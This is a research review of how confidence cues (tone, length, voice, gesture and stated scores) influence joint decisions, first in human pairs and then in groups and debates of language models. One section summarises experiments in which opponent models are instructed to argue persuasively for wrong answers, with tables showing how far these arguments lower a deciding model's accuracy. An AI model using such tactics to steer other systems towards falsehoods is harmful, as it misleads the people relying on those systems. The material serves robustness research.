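If the partners could report their impressions and their noise levels separately, the best possible result would be √(1² + 0.3²), or about 1.04, so the less skilled partner would still help slightly. Confidence combines impression and noise level into one quantity, so a listener can't tell a strong impression in an unreliable observer from a weaker one in a reliable observer.

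### Do pairs simply follow the more confident partner?

In *Does interaction matter?*, Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014) reanalysed the 29 pairs whose partners saw equally clear displays and used the marker, with or without talking. They compared the pairs' decisions with a rule that always picks the more confident partner's answer.

The rule did better than the better partner when the less sensitive one had more than about 60% of the other's sensitivity, and worse below that level. Real pairs matched the rule when their members were nearly equal in sensitivity, but outperformed it when one had less than about 80% of the other's. They had evidently learned something about how far to trust each other. Pairs more often followed the partner whose confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and this explained about 30% of the variation between pairs in whom they followed.

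The partners had 256 trials with feedback to learn this. Someone who hears a confident stranger once has no comparable record to judge by. Feedback may not be essential, though. Bang and colleagues cite an experiment in which pairs without feedback still benefited from working together, but more slowly.

Response time was a poor substitute for stated confidence. People generally answered faster when they were more confident, but a rule that picked the faster answer beat the better partner in only five of the 29 pairs. Because a programming error had corrupted some of the response times, Bang and colleagues could still tell who answered first but could not adjust for people who were habitually quick.

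The heuristic also fails when confidence doesn't track accuracy. In this experiment, people's confidence correlated only weakly with whether their decisions were correct (0.16 on average). *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025) summarises a study by Blanchard and colleagues in which errors increased more in overconfident pairs than in underconfident or well-calibrated ones.

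### What people convey through movement and touch

Two experiments tested what people can learn from each other's movements without speech. In *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* (Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel, 2021), partners each moved a handle left or right to choose which of two displays contained an odd item. If they disagreed, a motorised link connected their handles. Each could then feel the other's force, and a cursor followed the average of their movements.

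Pairs did better than their better member when the two had similar sensitivity, and worse when their sensitivity was very different. This matches the weighted confidence sharing model, although the trial counts imply that only four pairs differed that much. Joint decisions took about 2.9 seconds on average, compared with about 13.9 seconds in an earlier experiment with conversation, but the two experiments used different people and equipment.

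Early movement best predicted a pair's choice. The first handle to travel 5% of the way towards either side predicted 88.5% of joint decisions. The partner whose answer prevailed also pushed harder, with an average peak force of 0.75 newtons, compared with 0.43 for the other partner.

Pezzulo and colleagues interpret speed and force as signals of confidence. But force on a linked handle also moves the cursor, so a strong push can settle the decision without persuading anyone. They point out that joint decisions took longer than individual ones, which suggests that the partners negotiated. The extra time could also come from two people pushing in opposite directions. An experiment could separate the two explanations by letting people feel a partner's force without that force moving the cursor.

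Coucke, Heinrich and colleagues (2024), in *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making*, avoided much of this difficulty by having people move separately. Groups of two to four sat around a touchscreen with barriers that hid everything except their arms. They had to find which of four patches had a different orientation. Each person privately recorded an answer and a confidence rating, then slid a finger towards one of four targets. The trial ended when everyone had reached the same target.

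More confident people initially moved faster towards the answer they had chosen privately. Groups were more likely to adopt the answers of people who moved faster in the first second, whether those answers were right or wrong. At any given speed, though, people had more influence when their answer was right. A person's average accuracy across the session also predicted their influence, so people may have taken account of who had usually been right.

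Groups were about 11 percentage points more accurate than their average member, but 5 points less accurate than their best one. Only 11 of the 44 groups beat their best member, which is a demanding comparison because identifying that member takes a whole session of results. Groups became more accurate in the second half of the session but individuals working alone did not, which suggests that people got better at reading each other or at resolving disagreements.

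Unlike in the pair experiments, differences in skill within a group didn't predict whether the group would beat its best member, so it is unclear whether the rule about similar partners extends to larger groups. Coucke and colleagues also didn't assign anyone's speed, so a fast start may have made the others follow, or something else that came with it may have.

### Listeners who are unsure of themselves

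A confident speaker has the most influence on people who doubt their own answers. Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman (2026), in *Own and others’ confidence in social information use*, tested this in two experiments with American participants. In the first, 203 people saw a picture of 50 to 100 animals for six seconds and estimated the number. In the second, 213 people predicted state results in the 2020 US presidential election during the week before the vote. Participants rated their confidence, saw another participant's estimate and confidence rating, and could then revise their own estimate.

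The researchers measured how far people moved towards the other estimate:

adjustment = (second estimate − first estimate) / (peer's estimate − first estimate)

An adjustment of 0 means the person ignored the peer's estimate, 1 means they copied it, and 0.5 means they gave both estimates equal weight. Equal weight is the best policy on average if nothing else distinguishes the two estimates. People usually adjusted less than that, averaging 0.37 for the animals and 0.30 for the election.

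When participants had low confidence in their own estimate of the animals, a highly confident peer raised their adjustment by 0.12 compared with an unconfident one, against 0.05 when they had high confidence. For the election, the increases were 0.08 and 0.05. Participants with low confidence and highly confident peers adjusted most, by 0.50 for the animals and 0.37 for the election. Participants adopted the peer's estimate outright in fewer than a tenth of cases overall, so a peer's confidence mostly led them to compromise.

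In the animal experiment, unsure people gave confident peers' estimates the same weight as their own, which corrected their usual tendency to give others' estimates too little weight. But Gradassi and colleagues had chosen peer estimates that were always in the direction of the truth from the participant's estimate, so the experiment couldn't show how much harm a confident peer does by pointing the other way. Participants also received no feedback until the end and knew nothing about the peers' past accuracy, so they couldn't tell whether the confidence was justified.

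The people least able to check a claim respond most to the speaker's confidence, so someone who wants to mislead them can exploit this by sounding sure. GPT-4o-mini also changes its answers more readily when it has little confidence in them, though Cho and colleagues didn't vary how sure its peer sounded.

### Confident wording in a model's explanation

People also respond to the tone of model-written text, although perhaps not by trusting it more. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online participants a model's explanation of why the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable or unacceptable. Some explanations were sound, while others left out a necessary step, contradicted themselves or included an invented detail.

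The researchers assigned the tone at random, independently of these errors. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", neutral ones used "likely" or "suggests", and confident ones used "definitely" or "it is evident that". Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements:

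| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording significantly reduced the number of errors people reported but had no detectable effect on agreement or trust. Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording suppresses scrutiny.

The rates in the table don't fully establish that conclusion, because they appear to include the sound explanations. Across all tones, participants reported errors in 39.4% of explanations with a missing step, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail. These three rates average about 58%, but the three in the table average only 46%. Participants also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations, and including that rate would lower the 58% average to about 48%.

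Some of the drop may therefore reflect a change in criterion rather than sensitivity. Separating the two would require comparing the false alarms in each tone. The largest effect was on explanations with a missing step, so confident wording seems to have led people to miss more real errors, especially those already hardest to notice.

People who missed an error rated the explanation much like a sound one. Their average trust was 3.12, compared with 3.23 for sound explanations and 1.99 among people who noticed an error. Tone could therefore increase reliance on flawed reasoning indirectly, by making errors easier to miss. However, the link between missing an error and trusting the explanation is only a correlation, and people who already agreed with the verdict may have read the reasoning less critically.

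The lack of an effect on trust contrasts with the trivia experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, where a hedged opening led most people to look the answer up. Those participants saw only the opening, so they had little besides its tone to judge by. Park and colleagues' participants could read the whole explanation and probably had moral views of their own. Unlike human judges of AI debates, though, they didn't hear from an opponent who could point out the flaw.

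## Do voice, gesture, length and style change what models decide?

A longer argument for a wrong answer can persuade small models, at least, to abandon the right one. Rewording a message without changing its content has had little measurable effect. Most experiments on voice and gesture have tested whether models can use a speaker's tone or movements when the task requires it, and models often fail. No one seems to have tested whether a confident voice or posture makes groups of models more likely to accept a wrong answer.

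### More opponents, longer arguments

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that makes the final decision after reading answers from five peers. Some peers had instructions to argue persuasively for a particular wrong answer, and the others simply answered the question. The deciding model read the answers in random order and chose an option without explaining its choice. The paper was published at ACL in July 2026, but most of the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

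This table shows how often each model correctly answered social science questions from MMLU-Pro when its peers were copies of itself:

| Deciding model | No opponents | 1 opponent | 2 opponents | 3 opponents | 5 opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.5% | 55.5% | 53.5% | 49.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66.5% | 66.5% | 65.5% | 51.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | 61.5% | 57.0% | 36.0% | 0.5% |
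| GPT-4o mini | 65.5% | 66.0% | 64.0% | 58.0% | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 66.0% | 41.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.0% | 67.5% | 63.5% | 57.5% | 35.0% |

One or two opponents made little difference, but accuracy fell much further once opponents were in the majority. The reasoning model o4-mini's accuracy also fell when Ko and colleagues tested it on BBQ, a benchmark of short scenes designed to reveal social bias. Each scene has a version that contains the answer and a version that doesn't, for which the right choice is an option such as "unknown". On questions about race, three opponents lowered o4-mini's accuracy from 99% to 88% when the text contained the answer, and from 99% to 67% when it didn't.

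Part of this effect comes from the deciding model following its instruction to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents". Each added opponent also replaced an honest peer, which reduced support for the right answer while adding support for the wrong one.

To test length, Ko and colleagues used a single opponent and had it write anything from one sentence to three paragraphs. For Qwen2.5 14B on BBQ, that meant going from about 50 words to about 255. These are the deciding model's accuracies at the two extremes:

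| Questions | Qwen2.5 7B: one sentence | Qwen2.5 7B: three paragraphs | Qwen2.5 14B: one sentence | Qwen2.5 14B: three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ gender, answer in the text | 77.2% | 74.0% | 81.4% | 71.9% |
| BBQ race, answer in the text | 85.8% | 82.7% | 91.4% | 81.2% |
| BBQ gender, answer unknown | 97.9% | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| BBQ race, answer unknown | 94.0% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
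| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 35.5% | 33.5% | 42.8% | 42.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, social science | 55.5% | 54.5% | 66.5% | 65.5% |
| Choosing a software tool | 73.8% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |

When its opponent was long-winded, the larger model lost about 10 points on BBQ questions whose answer was in the text, but no more than 3 on anything else. Ko and colleagues suggest that one long-winded opponent can lower performance as much as a larger group can. That roughly fits the smaller model's results on BBQ. But on the BBQ questions whose answer was in the text, the larger model lost more from a second opponent (16 to 18 points) than from length.

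The 10-point drop may reflect caution more than length. Every BBQ question offers an option like "unknown", and opponents sometimes argued for it. In three of the four example transcripts that Ko and colleagues print, the deciding model chooses such an option even though the text contains the answer. A long argument for caution may persuade a model that has learned to avoid stereotypes. This would also explain why the larger model's results barely changed when "unknown" was already correct.

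A longer argument also contains more reasons, so the test can't separate the effect of length from the effect of extra content. The test didn't lengthen the honest peers' answers, so we don't know whether extra length would have helped them just as much.

### Capable opponents and rhetorical style

Ko and colleagues also replaced the opponents with stronger or weaker models and attributed the difference in scores to perceived expertise. The deciding model was not told which models had written the arguments, so it could only infer expertise from the text. With three opponents on MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 7B scored 29.9% against copies of itself, 25.2% against GPT-4o and 22.6% against Qwen2.5 14B.

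Family resemblance, the idea that a model finds arguments from its own family more persuasive, explains little, at least on this benchmark. Ko and colleagues use it to explain why GPT-4o had a weaker effect than Qwen2.5 14B despite being generally more capable. But Gemma 3 12B, which belongs to another family, lowered the score to 22.2%. When Qwen2.5 14B made the decision, it scored 31.3% against copies of itself, 31.5% against Claude 3.5 Haiku and 32.0% against Gemma 3 12B.

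A more capable model probably argues more plausibly for a falsehood and sticks more reliably to the option it has to defend. Either would lower the deciding model's accuracy even if that model didn't defer to expertise. Batra and colleagues' test is better evidence about the effect of credentials, because it changed a peer's title and track record but not its message.

To test rhetorical style, one opponent stressed its own credibility, another used formal logic and evidence, and a third appealed to emotion. No style made the opponents more effective against Qwen2.5 7B, and some made them slightly less effective. Against Qwen2.5 14B, credibility and logic lowered accuracy in every MMLU-Pro subject group. On BBQ, all three styles lowered the 14B model's accuracy by up to 7 points when the answer was unknown, but had no effect when the text contained the answer. Length had the reverse pattern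 in the same model, so a single weakness for showy arguments can't explain both results.

The credibility style comes closest to a confidence cue, but its effect is hard to interpret because the baseline was not neutral. The standard instructions already required opponents to be persuasive, and some required an argument that sounded confident and "impossible to doubt". The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a claim of expertise to an already assertive argument.

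### The same content in different words

In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed only the wording of messages and found almost no effect. They used Werewolf, a game in which two of seven players are secretly werewolves. The players discuss their suspicions each day and vote on whom to eliminate. DeepSeek's chat model played every role.

In this version of the game, a player first chooses the content of a remark in a structured form, such as a recommendation that player 2 vote against player 1, then puts it into words. So Li and colleagues could reword the remark and check that the content hadn't changed. They saved 30 games at the start of each day and replayed the day with one player's remarks reworded. Because the model doesn't behave the same way every time, they also replayed each day with no rewording. The two experiments took 4,335 replays.

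The first experiment reworded the speaker's statements with either simpler or richer vocabulary and sentence structure. Two researchers compared 14 pairs of simple and rich passages without knowing which was which, and both identified the simpler one every time. However, the rewording hardly affected the other players' votes. Without it, 14.2% of those votes changed from one run to the next. Simple wording raised that share by 2.1 percentage points and rich wording by 1.8, and both intervals included zero.

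The increases were larger when compared with a neutral paraphrase, at 4.2 and 3.9 points, because the neutral paraphrase happened to produce fewer changes than no rewording. Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. In the second experiment, blunt or friendly wording changed the figure by between −1.4 and +1.0 points, again with no significant effect.

Players also rated each other's reliability from 1 to 10. Without rewording, these ratings changed by 0.62 points on average, and no wording altered that average by more than about 0.01. Li and colleagues conclude that wording has no practically relevant effect on trust. Their main measure uses the size of each change but ignores its direction, so it can miss a modest shift in one direction. If the ordinary changes followed a bell curve around zero, lowering every rating by a quarter of a point would raise the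 average size of the changes by only about 0.03, roughly the upper limit of their intervals. In an exploratory analysis that considered direction, friendly wording lowered the ratings village players gave the speaker by 0.08 points.

Ignoring bluntness was sensible in this game because blunt remarks didn't help distinguish werewolves from villagers. In ordinary play, 87% of werewolves' confrontational remarks were blunt, compared with 88% of villagers' (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

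These results don't show that the players would ignore confidence, because the rewriter had to preserve the certainty of every remark and the politeness experiment left out a strategy that relies on hedging. Ni's firm and hedged notes did vary certainty, and they changed a model's answers considerably.

The two studies can both be right. Ko and colleagues' longer messages added arguments, while Li and colleagues changed only the wording. Ko's deciding model had little to go on besides the question and its peers' answers. A Werewolf player also has its own role, the record of earlier votes and the claims of several other players, which leaves less room for one player's wording on a single day to affect its decision. The studies also measured different outcomes. Ko and colleagues counted wrong answers, while Li and colleagues counted changed decisions, whether or not these helped the player's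 side. Because one vote in seven changed even when the text did not, the Werewolf experiment could easily miss an effect of one or two points.

### Hearing a tone of voice and acting on it

An audio-language model processes sound directly, so it could in principle respond to a confident voice. To use that voice as evidence, it would have to detect the cue, interpret it, and use that interpretation in its verdict. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) tested these abilities separately in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, using emotion instead of confidence.

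They used synthetic speech to record the same sentence in two emotional tones, such as angry and sad, and wrote a reply suited to each. In the basic test, a judge heard one recording and chose the better reply. In the matching test, it heard both recordings and matched each to its reply. A judge that used only the words would score 50% on either test.

A harder version used whole conversations in which the user became frustrated at one of two points. The right reply depended on which of the assistant's failures had caused the frustration. These are the scores when the prompt told judges to pay attention to the user's emotion or to where it changed:

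| Judge | Single sentence: basic | Single sentence: matching | Conversation: basic | Conversation: matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3% | 91.0% | 51.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7% | 83.1% | 53.0% | 79.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1% | 86.0% | 54.5% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 55.9% | 49.2% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 47.1% | 54.1% | 51.1% | 48.4% |

The Gemini models did well at matching single sentences, so they could clearly detect the difference. But they used it much less when they had only one recording, which is all a judge normally has. Five people took the basic test and scored between 62% and 100% on single sentences and between 88% and 92% on conversations, so some of the single sentences were hard for people too.

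To find out where judges went wrong, Miller and colleagues tested separately whether each judge could name the emotion in a recording and whether it could choose the right reply when the emotion was stated in text. On single-sentence items where Gemini 3 Pro passed both tests, it still failed the basic test 26% of the time. Guessing would produce a 50% failure rate, so the model may have ignored the voice on about half of these items. DeSTA2.5-Audio, an open model, failed 51% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

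GPT-4o passed all three tests on only 37% of single sentences, and it more often failed at the earlier step of identifying the emotion. On the harder conversations, even Gemini 3 Pro passed all three only 31% of the time. Repeating the single-sentence tests with human recordings gave very similar patterns, so the synthetic voices don't seem to explain the failures.

### Which vocal features can judges hear?

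Emotion is only a rough guide to how models would handle confidence. Confident speakers tend to talk faster, and *PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can hear speed and some other features directly. A judge heard two recordings and decided which better fitted an instruction, such as speaking quickly, stressing a particular word or whispering. It could also declare a tie, except in the speed test. Six people judged a sample of 50 pairs for each feature.

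| Judge | Speed | Emphasis: one recording better | Emphasis: tie | Style: same words | Style: different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.0% | 95.3% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 82.3% | 19.3% | 83.8% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 77.6% | 74.5% | 15.3% | 66.2% | 26.4% |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 76.0% | 79.3% | 9.0% | 83.6% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 61.9% | 65.1% | 10.2% | 44.6% | 32.9% |

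Gemini 2.5 Flash was nearly as good as people at judging speaking speed, so it can detect at least one vocal sign of confidence. It also judged style well when both recordings contained the same words, but fell to near the chance level of 33% when the words differed. The same happened with Kimi-Audio. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the words to judge speaking style. The two sides in a spoken debate normally use different words, so a model might struggle to compare how they sound.

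The judges also rarely recognised ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly declared a tie on only 19.3% of the emphasis pairs where neither recording stressed the word. Similarly, GPT-4o-mini nearly always picked the direct answer over an equally correct hedged one in Datta and Baitalik's experiment. If an audio judge is as reluctant to call two spoken answers equal, a small difference in voice might determine which one it picks. Jeon and colleagues didn't test this, because they asked only about the voices themselves.

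### When the voice changes the score

A voice can also affect a verdict without making it more accurate. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) asked audio models to rate the safety of conversations from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). They started with 100 harmless conversations and made 24,000 variants, each with one harmful turn.

One check used a speech synthesiser to re-record single turns of the harmless conversations, one at a time, without changing the words. This change in sound alone raised safety ratings by 0.014 to 0.031 on average, a tiny but consistent increase.

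In another check, Ivry and Watanabe made the words unintelligible but kept much of the tone. They reversed the recordings in stretches of 160 milliseconds, which preserves the speech's duration and pattern of loudness. They then measured how much prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech) affected the judge's ability to separate harmful conversations from harmless ones, using the average drop in the safety rating at the level of harm where that drop was smallest.

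Prosody shifted this measure for MERaLiON-2 by 0.055 with normal speech and by 0.088 with scrambled speech. The shifts were close to zero for Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. Prosody did affect how well those two models ranked levels of harm, even when the speech was scrambled.

A text-only control model showed no effect because its input never changed. Some audio models therefore respond to how speech sounds, independently of the words. Ivry and Watanabe conclude that whether this sensitivity helps depends on the model, and that it can make a judge less stable.

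That matters for deference because a voice can influence a judge that doesn't understand it. Miller and colleagues likewise found cases where a judge chose the right reply after failing to name the emotion, though some were probably lucky guesses. A confident voice may therefore influence a judge that fails a test of recognizing vocal cues and have no effect on one that passes. None of these audio experiments had a speaker defend a wrong answer in a more confident voice, so they don't measure how often that would persuade a judge.

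### Reading gestures and gaze

Language models can answer many questions about what body language means. *Mind the Motions* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) turned a dictionary of 407 nonverbal cues into multiple-choice questions, such as what crossed arms usually mean. The strongest models' answers matched the dictionary more often than four psychologists' answers. The questions gave no context, which may have put the psychologists at a disadvantage, and the dictionary is one author's account of what each cue means.

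Interpreting real behaviour was harder. The researchers (a different group from EMBER's) collected 1,022 four-second clips from films, sitcoms and reality shows, and labelled the most noticeable gesture or movement in each. Some cues had no psychological meaning in context, such as an obvious movement that expressed nothing. Viewers had to say what each cue meant, or recognise that it meant nothing:

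| Viewer | Meaningful cues | Meaningless cues |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 76.3% | 86.3% |
| Other people | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.9% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 65.5% | 30.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 66.0% | 29.5% |

The models did about as well as non-experts on meaningful cues, but were much more likely to find meaning where there was none. If newer models do the same, a model watching a debate might mistake a stray movement for a sign of confidence or doubt. This is a guess, because the experiment did not have models judge whether a speaker was right.

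The evidence on whether models can spot gestures is less clear than Lee, Jeong and colleagues suggest. In their yes-or-no test of whether a cue appeared in a clip, psychologists scored 89.0% and GPT-4o scored 45.4%, which is below chance. But InternVL3-2B, a very small model, scored 95.6%, better than any group of people. When the models had to pick the right cue from several options, InternVL3-2B scored 67.0% and GPT-4o scored 64.3%, with no human scores for comparison. The yes-or-no scores may therefore reflect a tendency to favor one answer more than an ability to see movements.

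In *From Vision to Interaction*, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026) put models into a live group instead of showing them clips. Their benchmark, ALIVE-Bench, places a vision-language model in a simulated room, where it sees the scene from its own position and can move, look at others, gesture and speak. In one scenario, the model joins a committee with no leader and has to help the group agree on a solution while getting as much of its own proposal adopted as possible.

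Xu and colleagues tested whether 12 models could recognise others' gestures, tell where they were looking, and infer their feelings and opinions. The models struggled to perceive gaze accurately. In a group discussion, a model that misreads gaze could miss who is addressing whom, or whether a speaker keeps eye contact with a listener.

This study comes closer to a real meeting than anything else here, but it doesn't measure deference to confidence. The outcome score records whether the model's proposal survived, not whether it was right. The model could speak and gesture together, so we can't tell from its success which of the two persuaded the group.

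The other committee members were also models, which Xu and colleagues designed to react to social signals such as distance and tone of voice. If a confident gesture persuaded them, that might be a result of the design. Their internal states agreed fairly well with human judgements (a correlation of about 0.72), so they may be reasonable stand-ins for people, but they can't show how models behave without such a design.

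### The experiment nobody seems to have run

A preliminary literature search found no experiment that independently varies both a nonverbal confidence cue and correctness in a group of models. Results from human groups can't substitute for one, because models may respond to these cues differently. People often follow whoever moves first or fastest, but a model may not detect the movement, may detect it but not be influenced by it, or may be influenced by something that people would dismiss.

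An audio version of the crossed design would be fairly simple to build. Researchers could have models answer a question, then play them right and wrong answers, each recorded in a firm and a hesitant voice, with the plain transcript as a baseline. They would also need to ask the models which voice sounded surer, to check that the models had detected the cue.

The test could include text-only models if the transcript described the delivery. Lee, Jeong and colleagues already label fast speech, high pitch and long pauses automatically, and the same labels could mark a firm or hesitant reading. This version would test whether models respond to a description of a confident voice, and their response to the sound itself may differ.

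## Should debating models see each other's confidence?

Showing debating models each other's confidence has raised accuracy by a few points in several experiments, mostly with small or older models. The gain depends on confidence scores that track accuracy, and getting such scores usually takes calibration or training. Most of these experiments also don't compare debate with a majority vote, which takes less compute and is often as accurate.

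### Why exchanging answers is not enough

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models debate among identical agents as counting. Each agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total. After each round, the agent adds one count for every answer it saw, including its own.

Suppose five agents each start with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five answers in the first round are right. An agent that adds those five answers to its own counts then has six for the right answer and four for the wrong one, which is still 60%. If all five answers are right, every agent's chance rises to 80%, and if none are, it falls to 30%. Averaged over all possible outcomes of the round, the chance stays at 60%, and the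 same holds for every later round. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The average doesn't change because the answers show only how similar agents tend to respond, which adds no new information about the question.

If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote on their first answers is right 68% of the time. After one round of debate in this model, this falls slightly to 67%. Each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but they have all been influenced by the same first answers, so they now tend to be wrong at the same time.

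Choi and colleagues compared votes and debates among five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Qwen's gap between voting and two rounds of debate comes entirely from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the two methods were within 0.2 points of each other. For Llama, voting was still 2.5 points ahead of debate when arithmetic was excluded.

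The counting model leaves out the possibility that an agent recognises a good argument. If agents who reconsider reach the right answer more often than not, as in Mansuri and colleagues' model, discussion can raise accuracy even when every answer has equal weight. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, found large gains on logic puzzles in which some players always tell the truth, some always lie and one may do either. A majority vote among three different models solved 17.3% of the four-player puzzles before debate and 69.3% after. On eight-player puzzles, the figure rose from 3.3% to 36.0%. The exchange of arguments may not explain all of the gain, because the debates used much more computation than the first answers and a stronger model could break ties. But agents can check a proposed solution to these puzzles against the rules, which should make good arguments easier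 to recognise than on many other tasks.

### Adding confidence to the count

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu and colleagues kept the counting model and changed the size of each count. Every agent attaches a confidence score to its answer, and its peers add that score, rescaled to a fraction, instead of a full count. An agent's new belief in the right answer is then:

(old count for the right answer + confidence placed on the right answer) / (old total count + total confidence)

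This is a weighted average of the agent's old belief and the share of the group's confidence that supports the right answer. If that share tends to be larger than the old belief, the belief rises.

In the example above, suppose that right answers have a confidence of 8 out of 10 and wrong ones have 4. A typical round has three right answers, which add 2.4 counts, and two wrong ones, which add 0.8. The counts go from 3 and 2 to 5.4 and 2.8, so the belief rises from 60% to 66%. Averaged over all possible rounds, it rises to 65%. If every answer had the same confidence, the belief would stay at 60%. If right answers had a confidence of 4 and wrong ones had 8, it would fall to 54%.

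Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that when more confident answers are more likely to be right, the expected belief in the right answer goes up as the debate continues (a submartingale). The proof assumes that confidence tracks correctness, so it can't show that any particular model's confidence does. It also assumes that agents weight their peers' answers in proportion to their confidence scores, but a real model might ignore the scores or overreact to them.

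The same condition applies to a vote. Suppose three agents answer a question with two options, and a weighted vote adds up their scores:

| Scores for the right answer | Scores for the wrong answer | Equal votes | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4, 4 | Wrong answer wins, 2 to 1 | Right answer wins, 9 to 8 |
| 4, 4 | 9 | Right answer wins, 2 to 1 | Wrong answer wins, 9 to 8 |

Someone who sees only the scores can't tell these cases apart. Weighting votes by confidence favors the lone confident agent in both cases, so it beats an equal vote only if that agent is right in more than half of such splits. A developer could check this on questions with known answers. The scores also have to differ enough to change the result. In Hao and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's average ratings were nearly the same for right and wrong answers, so weighting by them would rarely overturn a majority.

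Adding up confidence scores isn't the best way to combine them, even if they are perfectly calibrated. Suppose that one agent is 90% sure of the first option and two are 60% sure of the second. The second option wins with a total of 1.2 to 0.9. But if the agents err independently, the first agent's odds are 9 to 1, while the other two agents' combined odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, so the first option is four times as likely as the second.

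### ConfMAD

*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) presents ConfMAD, a system in which two different models see each other's confidence scores. GPT-4o-mini debated either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. Both models first answered alone, then took turns responding for two more rounds.

Lin and Hooi tested two kinds of confidence score from 0 to 100. The model reported one itself, and the other came from the probabilities it gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) of its final answer, averaged so that long answers weren't penalised. Of the several ways they tried to calibrate the scores, Platt scaling was the most reliable. It fits an S-shaped curve to a sample of questions with known answers, then uses the curve to convert a raw score into an estimated probability of being right.

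The benchmarks cover long calculations (BIGGSM), varied reasoning tasks (BBH), general knowledge (MMLU) and competition mathematics (MATH). "Calibrated" refers to Platt scaling:

| Partner and task | Better model alone | Debate, no scores | Self-reported, raw | Self-reported, calibrated | Token-based, raw | Token-based, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BIGGSM | 62.8% | 62.1% | 60.8% | 65.5% | 62.7% | 63.2% |
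| Llama, BBH | 71.8% | 73.0% | 76.3% | 76.7% | 74.8% | 76.3% |
| Llama, MMLU | 82.0% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 83.1% | 80.4% | 83.3% |
| Llama, MATH | 60.0% | 69.3% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 71.9% | 71.1% |
| Phi, BIGGSM | 76.0% | 69.3% | 70.8% | 73.0% | 69.4% | 74.7% |
| Phi, BBH | 71.8% | 73.8% | 76.0% | 78.1% | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| Phi, MMLU | 78.2% | 80.5% | 82.9% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 83.5% |
| Phi, MATH | 73.0% | 75.5% | 78.4% | 78.4% | 78.4% | 78.5% |

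Compared with a debate without scores, self-reported confidence raised accuracy by an average of 2.4 points when raw and 3.6 when calibrated. Token-based scores raised it by 1.7 and 3.3 points, respectively.

Part of the gain may come from how the system chose its final answer. It settled disagreements by taking the more confident model's answer when the debate included scores, and at random otherwise. This can't explain the whole gain, because the models also became more accurate individually. Llama's own final accuracy on BBH rose from 69.3% to 75.1% with calibrated token-based scores. But the prompts also included instructions to pay special attention to the scores and examine low-confidence answers more closely, and these instructions might have helped by themselves.

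Lin and Hooi didn't compare ConfMAD with a majority vote on independent answers. Each debate produced six answers, so a fair comparison would be a vote over six independent ones. On BIGGSM, Phi-4 alone did better than any of its debates with GPT-4o-mini.

Lin and Hooi's data also include real cases like the ones in the voting example. In the MMLU debates with Phi, they looked at questions on which one model was right, the other was wrong and their scores differed. After the first answers, the right model had the higher raw token-based score 60.8% of the time. Among the 99 such cases after the first round of debate, it had the higher score only 27.3% of the time, so picking the more confident model would have been much worse than chance. With calibrated scores, the right model scored higher 66.8% of the time after the first answers and 57.5% after the first round of debate.

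### DebUnc

*DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) tested whether models make good use of confidence once they have it. Three copies of a small model debated for three rounds, then settled the answer by majority vote. The main measure of uncertainty was token entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.

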